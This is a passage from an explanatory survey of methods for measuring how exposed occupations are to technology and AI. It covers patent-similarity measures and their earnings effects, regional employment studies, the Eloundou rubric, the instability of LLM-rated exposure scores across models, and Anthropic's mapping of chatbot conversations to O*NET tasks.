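Kogan and colleagues wanted to know whether a technology saves labour or augments it, so they divided each occupation's description into routine and non-routine tasks. They took about 90,000 sentences from the 1991 version of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O\*NET's predecessor, and used the language model GPT-4 to classify each one. Their prompt defined routine tasks much as Autor and colleagues had. GPT-4 classified 62% of the sentences as routine, 15% as non-routine and 22% as a mixture, which the researchers counted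 as non-routine.

The share of each occupation's tasks that GPT-4 labelled routine had a correlation of 0.81 with an established index of routine work. However, GPT-4 was trained on text written long after 1991, so it might label a task routine because a machine has since taken it over. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that today's technology could influence its answers. They also had GPT-4 sort the tasks by how much experience each requires, which gave similar results, although the same problem could affect this sorting.

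The central assumption is that a patent close to an occupation's routine tasks saves labour, while one close to its non-routine tasks augments labour. For instance, a system for processing medical savings accounts is closest to the routine tasks of insurance claims clerks, and a system for estimating construction costs is closest to the non-routine tasks of architects. The same patent can fall into different categories for different occupations. A method of copying DNA counts as labour-saving for laboratory technicians and labour-augmenting for biochemists. A patent can also count as both for a single occupation, as an automated loan-processing system does for loan officers.

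Most patents are minor, so Kogan and colleagues kept only "breakthroughs", the top 10% on a combined measure of novelty and influence. A breakthrough's text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of patents from the next five years.

They next calculated the cosine similarity between each breakthrough and each half of an occupation's description, using the TF-IDF-weighted averages of word vectors described earlier. They subtracted each year's average similarity because patents have become longer and more technical over time. As Seegmiller and colleagues did when comparing occupations, they then set scores below the 80th percentile to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1.

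Suppose the 80th percentile is 0.60 and the highest score is 0.90. A score of 0.75 becomes (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 0.5. A score of 0.66 becomes 0.2, and a score of 0.55 becomes 0. Without this step, thousands of weak matches could add up to a high exposure score.

The last step combines the similarities into a score for an occupation in a particular industry and year:

$$\xi_j(k,o,t) = \theta_j(o)\,\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{b \in B_{k,t}} \tilde{\rho}_j(o,b)\Bigr)$$

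Here $o$ is the occupation, $k$ is the industry, $t$ is the year, and $j$ is the task type, either routine or non-routine. The term $\theta_j(o)$ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are of type $j$. $B_{k,t}$ is the set of breakthrough patents that firms in the industry received that year, and $\tilde{\rho}_j(o,b)$ is the rescaled similarity between patent $b$ and the occupation's type $j$ tasks.

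Suppose 60% of a claims clerk's tasks are routine, and insurers receive two breakthrough patents in a year, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 to those tasks. The clerk's labour-saving exposure is 0.6 × log(1 + 0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.32. Four such patents, with similarities adding up to 1.4, would raise exposure to only about 0.53, because the logarithm makes each additional patent count for less. With no breakthroughs, exposure is 0, as it is for nearly half of all combinations of occupation and industry in a typical year.

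Claims clerks at a hospital would have a different score from claims clerks in another industry in the same year, because hospitals receive different patents. This variation between industries makes the measure testable, since the two groups of clerks do much the same work.

One weakness is that insurers may buy their software from a software company, which would own the patent. Kogan and colleagues therefore made another version that uses data on what industries buy from one another to assign digital patents to their likely users. The results were similar but somewhat less precise.

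### What happened to exposed workers' earnings

Kogan and colleagues tested the measure by linking US Social Security earnings records to a household survey that asks people their occupation. The data cover about 2.8 million person-years (one person observed in one year) from 1981 to 2016, for workers aged 25 to 55. The main regressions use about 1.2 million of these person-years. The earnings records follow individuals, so a clerk who loses a job and becomes a driver remains in the data.

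Kogan and colleagues measured the change in a worker's average earnings from the previous three years to the next five. They compared workers of similar age and earnings history who differed in exposure. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as a slump, or a whole occupation, such as a national fall in demand for clerks. They could then test whether clerks, for example, did worse relative to their colleagues in industries that had just received patents resembling clerks' tasks.

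Even this comparison could mistake cause for effect. If clerks in one industry are scarce or unusually well paid, firms have a reason to invent software to replace them, and the clerks' pay might have fallen anyway. Kogan and colleagues dealt with this using an instrument, a variable that predicts exposure but should have no other connection with later pay. Breakthroughs in one field of technology tend to follow breakthroughs in related fields, so they used advances from 5 to 20 years earlier in other fields to predict the number of breakthroughs in each field now. The instrument is

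$$Z_{j,o,k,t} = \theta_j(o)\sum_c \alpha_{j,o,k,c}\,\hat{N}_{c,t}$$

where $\hat{N}_{c,t}$ is the predicted number of breakthroughs in field $c$. The weight $\alpha_{j,o,k,c}$ is large if breakthroughs in that field used to come from industry $k$ and resemble the tasks of occupation $o$. A current shortage of clerks can't have caused advances in other fields many years ago. The instrument would still mislead if those advances affected the workers in some other way, for example if progress in telecommunications led to new office software and also made it easier to move office work abroad.

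The table shows the estimates without the instrument. Each is the percentage difference in earnings between a worker with median exposure and one at the 90th percentile.

| Workers | Labour-saving exposure | Labour-augmenting exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Lowest-paid quarter within their occupation and industry | −2.1 | −0.9 |
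| Highest-paid 5% within their occupation and industry | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| No college degree | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| College degree | −2.4 | −1.6 |

With the instrument, the overall estimates are −2.3% for labour-saving exposure and −1.2% for labour-augmenting exposure, though the second is too imprecise to rule out zero. The paper's discussion puts the loss from labour-saving exposure at 2.2 to 2.9%, but the estimates in its table range from 1.7 to 2.3%. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough in the Great Recession. Past wage growth did not predict later exposure, which is further evidence that firms were not aiming their inventions at overpaid workers.

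Labour-saving technology reduced earnings for nearly every group, in offices as well as factories. The main exception was occupations that depend on dealing with people, where neither kind of exposure had much effect. The average loss was 2.1%, but it was spread unevenly. Kogan and colleagues classed people as having probably lost their jobs if they left their employer and their earnings growth fell into the bottom fifth. Higher labour-saving exposure raised the chance of this by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Average earnings in that group fell by roughly 60%, so these few people account for about half of the average loss.

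### Why labour-augmenting technology can hurt the workers it helps

A technology that makes workers more productive can still reduce their earnings, partly because the people in an occupation change. Kogan and colleagues also used census data to follow groups of workers, each in one occupation and industry, over ten years. Moving from median to high labour-saving exposure cut a group's employment by 3.9% and its total pay by 4.6%. The same move in labour-augmenting exposure raised employment by 8.3% and total pay by 9.1%. These results support the labour-saving and labour-augmenting labels, which until then had rested on GPT-4's sorting of sentences. Estimates using the instrument were similar, although the employment loss from labour-saving technology was smaller and statistically uncertain.

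The growth in labour-augmented occupations went largely to newcomers. When exposure was high, people who entered these occupations earned 4.1% more relative to similar workers already there. This estimate is less reliable than the results for existing workers because it comes from only about 57,500 observations and people choose whether to enter an occupation.

Kogan and colleagues favour the explanation that some skills are specific to one generation of technology. An architect who has spent twenty years learning to estimate costs by hand has more to lose from estimating software than a recent graduate who has just learned to use it. This explanation fits the table, where the losses from labour-augmenting technology fall on older workers and those paid more than their peers.

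Better capital can replace workers in a task, but it also makes the task cheaper, which increases demand for it. In their model, pay for the task falls when $\nu > \psi$ and rises when $\nu < \psi$, where $\nu$ measures how easily capital replaces labour within the task and $\psi$ measures how strongly demand for the task responds to its cost. The values that best fit their results are 1.7 for $\nu$ in routine tasks, 0.9 for $\nu$ in non-routine tasks and 1.2 for $\psi$. Pay for routine tasks therefore falls and pay for non-routine tasks rises, but experienced workers can still earn less because some of their skill becomes obsolete.

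The group results also show why average pay is a poor guide to what happens to individuals. Imagine three clerks who earn $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000. New software eliminates the lowest-paid clerk's job and cuts the pay of the other two by 5%. Average pay among employed clerks rises from $50,000 to $57,000, although all three are worse off. In the census data, labour-saving exposure reduced a group's average earnings by only 0.7% over a decade, much less than individual workers lost over five years.

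Other workers in the same industry gained. The main comparison can't detect this because it removes everything that affects a whole industry, so Kogan and colleagues also compared workers in the same occupation and broad sector but different detailed industries. An industry whose overall exposure was one standard deviation higher had about 6% more productivity growth over five years, and its workers' earnings grew by 2.5% more once their own exposure was taken into account. A claims clerk in an inventive industry might lose from software that handles claims but gain from the industry's growth, while a colleague whose tasks don't resemble any patent would only gain. The evidence for these gains is somewhat weaker because industries that invent a lot may also grow for other reasons.

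### TechXposure and employment in regions

In *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024) studied how a wave of technology affects employment in a whole region. They built TechXposure, a public database of how relevant 40 digital technologies are to each industry and occupation. Starting from 190,714 inventions patented between 2012 and 2021, they used a sentence transformer to turn each patent's title into a vector. They then used a clustering program to sort the vectors into 40 groups, including 3D printing, cloud computing, industrial automation and machine learning.

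The patent titles come from a commercial database whose staff rewrite them in a standard form, so that the first part names the invention and the second explains how it works. Prytkova and colleagues compared each part with every sentence in the official description of an industry or occupation and kept the highest similarity. In their example, the two parts of the title of a patent for choosing television advertisements from a viewer's online profile scored 0.46 and 0.37 against the advertising industry. Using both parts to judge a match filters out many accidental resemblances. On average, each patent was linked to about four industries. The exposure score adds up the similarities for each technology, giving more weight to patents that other patents cite often.

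TechXposure, unlike Kogan and colleagues' measure, does not classify tasks or technologies in advance as replacing or helping workers. Clerical workers and machine operators have the highest average exposure in the European version. In the American version, office and administrative occupations, which include customer service representatives, are near the top, behind computing occupations.

Prytkova and colleagues calculated each region's exposure by averaging the exposure of its sectors, weighted by their shares of the region's employment in 2010. If 30% of a region's workers were in a sector with exposure of 3 and the rest were in a sector with exposure of 1, the region's exposure would be 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6. They then compared regional exposure with the change in the share of people in work between 2012 and 2019, across 320 regions in 32 European countries. Prytkova and Petit (2025),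 in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, a companion paper with the same main title, did the same for 741 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market.

The table gives the change in employment, as a percentage of the population, that went with a one-standard-deviation increase in a place's exposure.

| Place and group | Change in percentage points |
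|---|---|
| Europe, all workers | +0.91 |
| Europe, low-skilled | +0.53 |
| Europe, middle-skilled | −0.30 |
| Europe, high-skilled | +0.70 |
| United States, all workers | +0.67 |
| United States, aged 25–44 | −0.45 |
| United States, aged 45–54 | +0.43 |
| United States, high school diploma only | −0.16 |
| United States, bachelor's degree or more | +0.35 |

The overall effects are equivalent to about 1.8% more employment in Europe and 1.1% more in the United States. But some groups lost, including Americans in their late twenties and thirties, and the gain for low-skilled Europeans is statistically weak.

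These results are less secure than the number of regions suggests. Each region's exposure combines scores for the same ten sectors, and a few large sectors dominate. Prytkova and colleagues calculate that the European data therefore contain the equivalent of only about six independent shocks. Their instrument recalculates exposure without European patents, in case European inventors were responding to local labour markets. This hardly changed the sector scores (the correlation was about 0.99) because only 7% of the patents were European. The instrument therefore can't help much with the more serious worry that sectors such as information technology and professional services may have been growing for other reasons.

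Some evidence counts against that worry. Regional exposure did not predict overall employment changes between 2002 and 2009, before the patents existed, though it weakly predicted growth in high-skilled employment. The European result also holds without the most exposed regions. In the United States, Prytkova and Petit found almost no effect (−0.04 points) when they gave every commuting zone equal weight, but a gain of 0.48 points after they dropped the least populated tenth of zones. They attribute the difference to outliers among very small zones.

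Prytkova and colleagues also estimated the effect of each technology separately, controlling for exposure to the others. Machine learning and industrial automation reduced employment, while 3D printing and e-learning raised it. This ranking is tentative because the estimates for forty technologies are based on only ten sectors.

### How workers can lose while regions gain

Kogan and colleagues found that exposed workers' earnings fell, while Prytkova and colleagues found that regional employment rose. Both can be true because the first study followed individual people and the second counted how many people in a place had work. Suppose an insurer in a small city installs software that handles claims. Ten clerks lose their jobs and soon find worse-paid work in shops. The software lets the insurer cut its prices and win customers, so it hires fifteen people who were previously out of work. Employment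 in the city rises by fifteen, even though the ten clerks earn less.

Another difference is that the regional estimates include gains shared by an entire industry, while the main estimates from Kogan and colleagues exclude them. Kogan and colleagues did find such gains when they looked for them. They also found rising employment in occupations exposed to labour-augmenting technology, which could account for some of the regional growth.

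The technologies and periods also overlap only partly. Kogan and colleagues studied breakthroughs of every kind, including chemical and mechanical ones, from the 1980s onwards. TechXposure covers digital technologies during seven years when Europe and the United States were recovering from the financial crisis.

The finding of losses to exposed workers is better supported than the finding of regional gains. It comes from comparisons between many occupations in many industries over more than three decades, while the regional finding comes from a few sectors in one period. The regional gains also don't show that digital technology raised employment nationally, since an exposed city could have grown by taking business from a less exposed one.

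### What patents leave out

Some of the software that companies use is never patented. Developers keep some programs secret and publish others openly, and a firm that uses a general-purpose language model to answer customers' questions may have nothing new to patent. A patent-based score could therefore miss much of the technology that affects customer service representatives.

Patents are a poor measure of very recent inventions. Meindl and colleagues found that the number of patents in their database dropped sharply for the last few years because of the delay between filing and publication. The test Kogan and colleagues use to identify breakthroughs involves a longer wait because it depends on patents from the following five years. Nobody can apply it in full to a 2023 patent until 2028, so it is more useful for studying past technology than for early warning.

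A patent's dates also don't show when employers began to use the invention. Kogan and colleagues date each breakthrough by the year the patent was issued, typically about three years after the application. The inventor's own firm may already have been using the invention by then, and other firms may not adopt it until years later. These timing errors tend to make an estimated effect look smaller than it is. Kogan and colleagues found slightly larger losses over ten years than over five, but with the delay of 10 to 20 years that Meindl and colleagues report, some of the effect would come after both periods.

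The measure also omits price, which is central to the theory. Kogan and colleagues model technological progress as a fall in the quality-adjusted price of the capital that does a task. Their data contain no such prices, so they use the similarity between texts as a proxy. Two programs that do a clerk's routine work would get the same score if their patents used the same words, even if one cost $5,000 a year and the other $80,000. An employer paying the clerk $45,000 would have a reason to buy only the cheaper one.

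## Rating tasks with people and language models

Patents arrive late and omit unpatented software. A quicker way to measure exposure is to ask members of the public, people who know the technology well, or language models to read a description of the work and judge whether AI could help with it. They can rate a new system in the week it comes out, but their ratings are opinions and depend heavily on who the raters are and how the question defines exposure.

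### Linking AI applications to abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans built AI Occupational Exposure, one of the standard indices, without rating any tasks. They linked AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities that O\*NET records for each occupation, such as oral comprehension. They based the links on a crowd's judgments of how closely the applications relate to the abilities, as Rai (2026) notes in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that the crowd associated with AI.

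Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that AI's link to oral comprehension is 0.8 and its link to manual dexterity is 0.1. If an occupation's importance ratings for these two abilities are 4 and 1, its score is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 5, or 0.66. If the ratings were reversed, the score would be 0.24.

The index is easy to apply to any occupation because abilities are broad, but that breadth also limits it. A hostage negotiator and a telephone sales agent both depend on listening and speaking clearly, and the index does not measure what they use those abilities for. Such indices score analytical, administrative and managerial jobs highest, as the ILO brief observes, whereas older automation measures pointed to lower-paid routine work. Rai argues that the Felten index largely captures how cognitive a job is.

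### The Eloundou rubric

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked about tasks directly. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their test is whether access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The raters put each task in one of four classes:

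| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar interface, halves the time |
| E2, exposure with further software | The model alone falls short, but software that someone could build on top of it would halve the time |
| E3, exposure with images | Halving the time depends on image capabilities; the analysis counts this class with E2 |

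Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters find it easy to apply, and in their trials it roughly matched whether a model could do the core of the task. Oddly, a tool that saved 40% of the time on every task in a job would leave the job's exposure at zero, while a tool that halved the time for one task in ten would raise it.

The researchers themselves, along with annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, used the rubric to rate O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of the tasks. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks using a slightly different version of the rubric, which the researchers had reworded until GPT-4's answers were closer to a sample of human ratings.

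The human raters knew the technology well but not most of the jobs, and they usually didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. Without the occupation, the right answer could be impossible to find. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques at a window and an online merchant emailing order confirmations. Software might do nearly all of the merchant's task but very little of the cashier's.

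People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 for 81% of tasks. Each put only about 15% of tasks in that class, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The correlation between their labels was 0.22 for E1 alone and 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted as one class. The raters evidently agreed more on whether AI could help at all than on whether it would need extra software to do so.

The raters also found some kinds of work hard to judge. In meetings and negotiations, a model might help only if several people changed their habits. In counselling, norms call for human judgement or empathy. Making reservations was hard to rate because older software can already do it.

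The study found that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Exposure tended to rise with pay. None of the workers in jobs that need the least preparation were in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5, compared with 34.5% of workers at the fourth of O\*NET's five preparation levels and 26.5% at the fifth.

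As with other exposure measures, a high rating doesn't mean that anyone uses AI for the task. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but when Massenkoff and McCrory measured observed exposure in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, they found no sign of people using the company's model, Claude, for it.

### How much credit to give software that nobody has built

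To turn the classes into a score for an occupation, someone has to decide how much an E2 task counts. The general formula is

$$\text{score} = s_1 + \delta\, s_2$$

where $s_1$ is the share of the occupation's work in E1, $s_2$ is the share in E2 or E3, and $\delta$ is the credit for exposure that needs more than the model alone. Eloundou and colleagues published three versions. Alpha sets $\delta$ to 0 and counts direct exposure only, zeta sets it to 1, and beta, the version they prefer and most later studies use, sets it to one half.

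Consider an occupation that spends 30% of its time on E1 tasks, 40% on E2 tasks and 30% on E0 tasks:

| Credit for E2 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 + 0 × 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ½ | 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 | 0.7 |

The job and the technology are the same in every row. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that AI could speed up less than a third of the work or more than two-thirds of it, depending on the row.

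The example uses shares of time, but Eloundou and colleagues had no such data, so they gave tasks that O\*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. They gave half credit for exposure that depends on further software because using a model that way takes additional investment. That is a sensible reason for a discount, but not for one half in particular. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only existing language and code capabilities count, and up to 49% do if other generative models and further software are included.

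### The same rubric with different models

GPT-4's ratings can stand in for human ones across thousands of tasks at little cost. That is useful only if the answers don't depend much on the choice of model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested this by giving the same rubric and identical tasks to three newer models. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and their means ran from 0.14 to 0.51, according to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*

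Some accounts of the study interpret those two figures differently. Yin's opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes them as the shares of occupations with high direct exposure, but they are means. If every occupation had 14% of its tasks exposed, the mean would be 0.14 and no occupation would be highly exposed.

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed in more exposed and less exposed groups after a given date. For individual workers, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings and positive but insignificant with another's. Chance could easily account for the positive estimate, so it is not evidence that AI created jobs. But the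 choice of model could determine whether a researcher reported job losses or no significant effect.

The three models are about the same age, so progress in AI can't explain most of the gap between their scores. The gap seems to come from different interpretations of the question. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, Claude's answers expressed confidence that AI tools could manage and supervise people, and it gave high scores to chief executives and factory supervisors whom Gemini rated very low. Neither rating is unreasonable, because software can draw up a supervisor's rota and write the performance reviews, but whether that halves the time spent supervising depends on what counts as supervising.

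*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement in the Yin study was greatest for supervisory jobs and for those that mix thinking with physical work. Purely physical and purely linguistic jobs got more stable ratings. This is a problem for using the scores to set policy, because the more stable ratings mostly confirm what is already obvious, such as that roofers are less exposed to chatbots than translators are.

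### Levels and rankings

An index can get the level of exposure wrong and still rank occupations usefully, but the evidence on rankings is mixed. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the Yin study, quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate". Other studies found much more agreement.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They weighted the ratings by how important survey respondents said each activity was in their own jobs. The correlation between any two models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the score levels differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching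 companies did, whereas rerunning one model with the same prompt hardly affected the ranking.

How Henseke and colleagues designed the rating exercise probably explains some of the difference from Yin's result. They asked the models for the probability of each class instead of a single label, and told them which group of occupations they were rating. They also averaged over many broad activities, so errors on single activities can cancel out.

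Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink likewise got stable scores by asking narrower questions. Their index concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training rewards its successes. A model first decides whether a task needs a physical body, and if so the task scores zero. It then rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight points, such as whether a computer could check the result and whether software could cheaply imitate the setting. The task's score is

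$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average of the eight ratings, so an average of 5.5 gives 50. Scores for occupations from their main model had correlations of about 0.97 with those from each of two others. Some of this agreement is easy to come by, because about 44% of tasks fail the physical test and the models seldom disagree about which ones. But correlations for single tasks were also high, at 0.87 to 0.90.

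The narrower question also produces a different list of jobs, so a stable score is stable only for the question asked. Power plant operators and railway conductors score high on exposure to reinforcement learning but low on the Eloundou measure, because their work involves little text but a computer can check the results. Musicians and chief executives show the reverse.

The choice of model affects some conclusions more than others. Henseke and colleagues repeated their analyses with each of the nine models. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed under all nine, and differences between the models accounted for only about 5% of the uncertainty in the estimate. The gap had begun to narrow before ChatGPT, so the narrowing does not show an effect of AI. In an analysis of job advertisements, differences between the models accounted for 92% of the uncertainty, because the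 number of advertisements was so large that hardly any sampling error remained.

Using a panel of models reduces this problem. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, used fourteen models to rate exposure to language models. Reliability was 0.81 for a single model and at least 0.95 for the panel, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting scores correlated at 0.79 with the Felten index and at 0.73 to 0.77 with the Eloundou ratings that give E2 full credit.

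But a panel can agree and be wrong. Henseke and colleagues write the rating that model $r$ gives to item $c$ as a sum of four terms, which in slightly different notation is

$$G_c(r) = G_c^{*} + b_c + d_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^{*}$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error that all the models share, $d_c(r)$ is the systematic error of one model, and $u_c(r)$ is noise. Suppose true exposure is 0.4, the shared error is 0.2, and three models have individual errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Without noise, their ratings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.6, which is still 0.2 too high, and adding more models with the same shared error wouldn't remove that error. Shared errors are quite likely because the models were trained on much the same text, including a lot of commentary about which jobs AI will affect.

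A panel also needs a rule for combining its answers. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Terminator Economy*, had three small open models rate how well AI and robots could do each O\*NET task, from 1 to 5. They used the majority rating, or the lowest if all three differed. For the task of teaching procedures to staff, the ratings were 2, 3 and 2, so the task got a 2. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 would also have produced a 2, although their average is 3.3. This rule limits the influence of a model that overestimates AI, but it lowers the index when all three ratings differ.

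### Giving the models evidence

A model given only a task statement has to rate it from what it learned in training. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0 to 1 changed the label on more than 20% of tasks rated this way. When the models also received relevant news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed. The added evidence makes the ratings easier to reproduce but not necessarily right, because a model given the same misleading article each time will also produce consistent ratings.

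The same three researchers later ran a larger test. For *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O\*NET. They updated the Eloundou rubric to describe a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Each model rated every task twice, once without extra context and once with three additions:

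- up to five passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts
- six O\*NET ratings of the occupation's working conditions, such as how often people meet face to face
- an instruction to split the task into parts and choose the label from the part that takes up most of the time

The last of these stops a small exposed part of a task from deciding the label for the whole task. For example, if a nurse's task includes writing a note, which a model can do in seconds, but the nurse spends most of the time examining the patient, the task should be labelled E0.

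Without the added articles, working conditions and instruction, the seven models' average score was 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the 2023 benchmark, the published GPT-4 ratings. With them, the average was 0.31, and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The models received all three additions together, so it is unclear which lowered the scores most.

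The added evidence did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The benchmark ranked a task for which people have used Claude above a task with no recorded use 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The average of the seven models did so 81% of the time without the added evidence and 80% with it. Averaging several models therefore seems to have helped more than adding evidence, although part of the gain arises because an average can take many values and the benchmark only three. For occupations, the added evidence did raise the correlation with Claude use, from 0.60 to 0.66.

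Mouchel and colleagues also made a version that weights the models so that their combined score follows Claude use more closely. It gives half of the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. With evidence, court reporters fall from 0.96 on the benchmark to 0.21 in this version, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89, and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. The occupations with the largest falls involve physical presence or real-time interaction, while those with the largest rises mostly involve analysis and working with documents.

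These revisions are plausible, but nobody with experience of the jobs has checked them. A court reporter has to record speech as it happens, which a model given only "transcribe proceedings" might not account for. But the articles come mainly from business and technology outlets, which report on office software far more than on courtrooms or clinics, so a low score could mean only that journalists have written little about AI in that job. The comparison with the benchmark also combines the effects of several changes, because the models, rubric and prompt all differ from those of 2023.

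The weighting also affects who would get help. Under the benchmark, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Weighting by Claude use lowers that share to 0.5% and raises the share for the highest-paid fifth from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that used this cut-off with the Claude-use weights would exclude almost all low-paid workers, partly because people in well-paid office jobs use Claude more. Mouchel and colleagues recommend equal weights for describing what AI can do.

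### What new ratings can and cannot settle

The largest difference between the seven models and the benchmark concerns software that does not exist yet. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, whereas the newer models, when they had the evidence, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. The comparison therefore depends on the credit that E2 and E3 receive. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5:

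| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 benchmark | Seven models with evidence, equal weights | Seven models with evidence, weighted by Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

On the benchmark, the same ratings give 5.5 million exposed workers (about 4%) with no credit for E2 and 74.1 million (about 57%) with full credit. The count jumps in the middle because many occupations resemble the earlier example with 30% of its time in E1 and 40% in E2, which scores exactly 0.5 with half credit. A little more credit puts everyone in such an occupation above that threshold. Both newer versions give a higher count than the benchmark with no credit and a lower one with full credit, so whether the evidence raised or lowered exposure depends on the credit chosen.

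New ratings can account for newer AI capabilities. The 2023 scores describe what GPT-4 and software built around it seemed able to do. A general-purpose agent that can use a browser may now be able to do a task that needed custom software then, and such a task should move from E2 to E1. New ratings can also avoid relying on one model, as the panels do.

Running the old rubric on a newer model is not enough. The Financial Times reports that GPT-5 rated jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. Part of the rise may reflect real progress in AI, and part may come from GPT-5 applying the rubric more leniently. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because the technology being studied is also used to measure it, and Equitable Growth says the scores assume, among other things, that a chatbot can judge its own capabilities. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the same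 model rate both the 2023 system and the current one, using written evidence of what each can do. Any difference between the two sets of ratings could then not be due to a change of rater.

Most researchers use existing scores rather than rating tasks again. Lund and colleagues list studies from 2024 to 2026 that take the 2023 scores as given, including one of Denmark that converts them to international occupation codes and one of the United Kingdom that converts them to British codes. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's half-credit scores and the 2021 version of the Felten index. Old scores are useful for studying what happened to the occupations that looked exposed when ChatGPT appeared. This requires a measure from about that time, and one that changed every year would make the groups hard to follow. Old scores are much less suitable for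 deciding whom to retrain in 2027.

Re-rating tasks cannot determine how much credit to give software that has not been built. Mouchel and colleagues call this a normative choice that no data can settle, which is perhaps slightly too strong. Researchers could learn how quickly such software tends to arrive by checking how many of the tasks that GPT-4 put in E2 in 2023 now have the software they needed. But the right credit would still depend on the purpose of the measure. Tools that nobody had built matter little for a study of hiring in 2023, but a college planning a four-year course has good reason to count them almost in full.

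## Measuring exposure from records of AI use

Ratings are opinions about what AI could do for a task. Researchers can also use AI companies' records of chatbot conversations to see which tasks people already use AI for. To turn these records into exposure scores, they have to match each conversation to a task and then decide how much use a task needs to count as exposed.

### From a conversation to a task

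Anthropic publishes a series of such studies, the Economic Index. The first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), matched one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans to O\*NET tasks. It used Clio, a tool in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only aggregated results.

O\*NET has too many task statements for Claude to choose from all at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude picks the broad heading that best fits a conversation, then the best narrower heading under it, then the best task under that. If it picks the wrong broad heading, it can't reach the right task. Claude might place a request for help with a letter about a disputed bill under office work, then customer complaints, then a task of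 customer service representatives.

A classifier therefore matches conversations to tasks, and embeddings can matter only in the earlier step of grouping similar tasks to build the tree. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) instead describes Clio as turning conversations and tasks into vectors and assigning each conversation to the nearest task, but Anthropic's description doesn't support this.

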